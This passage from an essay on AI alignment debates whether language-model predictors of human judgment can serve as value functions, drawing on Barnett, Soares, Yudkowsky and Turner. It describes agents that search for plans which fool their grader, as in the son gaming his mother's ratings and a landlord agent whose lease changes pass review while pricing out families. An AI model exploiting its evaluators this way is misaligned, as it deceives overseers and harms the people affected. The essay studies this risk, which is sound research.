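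He recalled a test Yudkowsky had described. Suppose an AI isn't sure whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It could construct an example that looks good to people but isn't. People would rate the example highly, and the AI would conclude that its objective is the thumbs-up. A model that predicted the thumbs-up perfectly would make the same mistake of rating the example highly.

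Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, which understands far subtler moral questions than the one about the flat tyre. He argued that if ordinary people can single out concepts worth optimising, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't do by, say, 2028.

Soares replied that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligence could safely optimise. He thought that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for working out what is worth pursuing. He did not expect the models then on the way to invent an indirect proposal such as coherent extrapolated volition if developers trained them only on text from before 1990 and asked them what superintelligent machines should do. He thought that even a model that did would not be a safe substitute for careful people,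 because small flaws in its picture of how people reflect could lead to very different futures.

Soares and Barnett disagree less than their exchange suggests. Soares eventually described Barnett's point as evidence that values are easier to extract from human data than he had supposed, and Barnett agreed that this was the closest reading. But Soares considered the whole task of choosing something worth optimising to be less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so someone could accept all of Barnett's evidence and remain nearly as pessimistic.

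### Two meanings of "human values"

Another reader of the exchange thought that much of it came from two meanings of "human values": what people say when asked about their values or about particular cases, and what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Anyone can get the first by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. Finding the second might require concepts and arguments that nobody has thought of yet, so it could be as hard as making a scientific discovery.

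Barnett's argument is strong on the everyday meaning, and the evidence from 2026 has strengthened it. On the idealised meaning, a model can match people's answers very well without showing that it knows their values, since the people may not know them either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data could fully define a category like "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them.

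Barnett accepts that building a superintelligence to run the world by itself, the most ambitious version of the problem, would need something like idealised values. But MIRI had recommended starting with AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Barnett treats idealised values as an aspiration rather than the minimum for avoiding disaster. He cites Yudkowsky's remark that when he called alignment difficult, he meant that even building an AI that won't kill everyone is hard.

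How good a value function has to be therefore depends on the agent's job. The value function for an agent that collects rent on a few flats doesn't have to capture what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection, but it does have to count a tenant losing their insulin as bad. Most people would judge it bad if they knew about the fridge.

### When a person's judgment is good enough

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgment. Whether he was right depends a good deal on the kind of case.

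Suppose a tenant has fallen two months behind on rent after a hospital stay, and the AI agent has to choose between a repayment schedule and an eviction notice. Human judgment is good enough in this case. Most people would favour the schedule, a current model would almost certainly predict that, and the tenant could object if the judgment were wrong.

*Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) argues that people have an "ethical compass" that lets them break with a harmful culture, whereas developers train language models only on that culture and on people's reactions to the models' outputs. Rathje allows that such a compass might emerge in a model anyway. But an AI that followed a perfect predictor of majority opinion in 1955 would have refused to rent to a gay couple every time, while a few actual landlords would have accepted them.

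Suppose the agent manages 3,000 flats and proposes 40,000 linked changes to leases and repair schedules. Each change is legal and looks harmless, but after five years no family with children can afford to live in the area. Nobody could keep the whole plan in mind, so people would judge a summary, and an accurate predictor would reproduce whatever they failed to notice. A strong model might work out the effect on families and could then judge the plan better than a person, but evidence that it matches people on short dilemmas wouldn't show that. Barnett's point that plans are easier to check than to produce may not apply if the agent has searched for plans that pass the check.

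Unfamiliar cases are harder still. For example, the tenant might be a software copy of a human mind, which the agent could pause for six months to save rent. Being paused could be like sleep, imprisonment, or death followed by revival. Annotators have never dealt with such a tenant and might change their answers several times in an afternoon. The predictor would still return a number, based on whichever familiar case the description most resembled, but the annotators would have no settled opinion for it to match.

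Yudkowsky thinks that even small gaps in a value function could ruin the future. For example, if an AI respected every human value except the dislike of boredom, people might spend eternity replaying a single excellent experience. Katja Grace objects that examples like this involve rather special kinds of small difference. A function that was slightly wrong in some ordinary way might make the future only slightly worse.

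### Turner's argument against maximising a grader

The alignment researcher Alex Turner had argued in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), a year before Barnett's essay, that the design itself was the mistake. Turner considers systems in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them. An actor whose only goal is a high score has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The landlord's agent has the same structure, with the predictor as grader.

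Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about those things, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. The two versions of the son act alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve him. The son who cares about her evaluations begins to spend time near the gym. As he becomes cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgment, until he can get an enormous rating by scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted. The son who cares about working hard and behaving well has no reason to use these tricks, because they don't involve any work.

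Even if the mother's evaluations were far more accurate, the first boy would still look for the remaining mistakes. Turner thinks the same would happen with goals as simple as planting flowers or making diamonds, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause. He estimated about a 95% chance that developers will fail to make a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

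A wider search can also cancel a gain in accuracy. When one plan in 1,000 fooled the predictor, comparing 1,000 plans gave the agent a 63% chance of choosing a bad one. If only one plan in a million can fool the predictor, that search is very safe, but the chance returns to 63% when the agent compares a million plans. An agent that deliberately looks for the predictor's weaknesses would need far fewer attempts to find a plan that fools it.

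Turner doesn't think people work like the first boy. Someone might think of five ways to spend the day with their brother and pick the one that sounds the most fun. They use an inner score to choose, but their purpose isn't to get a high score, so they would turn down a plan that merely tricked them into expecting fun. Turner's preferred agent would likewise evaluate plans while caring about something in the world. His argument is also compatible with using a grader during training, since rewarding good behaviour need not produce an agent that wants rewards, although the work on reward-seeking suggests that it may.

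One early reply was that searching through many plans is too useful to give up, so someone will have to find out how to do it safely. Turner answered that he objected to designs that force developers to solve the needlessly hard problem of building a grader that no plan can fool, not to planning itself.

Other critics doubted that an agent with values of its own avoids the problem. If a programmer tries to make an AI value diamonds, the AI may end up with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. It will then make things that the programmer regards as cheating and the AI regards as a clever way to get more diamonds. The conflict is the same as before, except that the programmer now has no part in the AI's decisions. A person also becomes more likely to be fooled by a plan as they consider more of them, so the two kinds of agent may differ only in degree.

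Another objection was that Turner had imagined a poor grader. A good one would have access to the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and would reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without also improving the grader. Developers also need good grading to train an agent with the right values. If they mistakenly reward an AI in training for holding a picture of diamonds up to its camera, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds.

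Turner's claim needs a limit, because a grader that gives 1 to a single plan people have already checked, and 0 to everything else, leaves nothing to exploit. Turner agreed, and restricted the claim to cases where people want the agent to find a good plan they could not have specified themselves. The restricted claim still covers most of the reasons for wanting a value function, but it does not apply when, for example, a landlord writes four acceptable letters and lets the agent choose among them.

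These objections weaken Turner's case for the alternative more than his case against maximising a predictor. Nobody has shown how to give an AI the second boy's values reliably, or how to check that it has them. But a predictor that receives one sentence about each plan falls far short of the critics' ideal grader, which sees the actor's reasoning and improves as the actor does.

### What the participants have said since

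A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his essay but regretted its careless wording, which many readers had taken as a claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. He restated his main point more simply, saying that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected it to pursue a fixed goal to its literal extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant instead.

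That is good news about language models, but it doesn't support using one as a value function. Developers haven't built these models to search for whatever maximises a fixed score, which may be part of why they behave sensibly. A designer who builds an agent to maximise a score based on a sensible model's opinions recreates the kind of system people worried about in 2015.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case again in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They think safety research is necessary but expect it to succeed. The word "unfalsifiable" in their title recalls Barnett's request in 2023 for a prediction he could check.

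The argument is now mostly about what AI systems come to want, not whether they know what people would say. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that responds to the book, discusses the fear that training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards but could lead to catastrophe when a more powerful system meets unfamiliar situations. The essay treats this concern as serious, but less so than Yudkowsky does. A more accurate predictor might help the developers of an agent with such drives notice bad plans, but it would not change what the agent wants.
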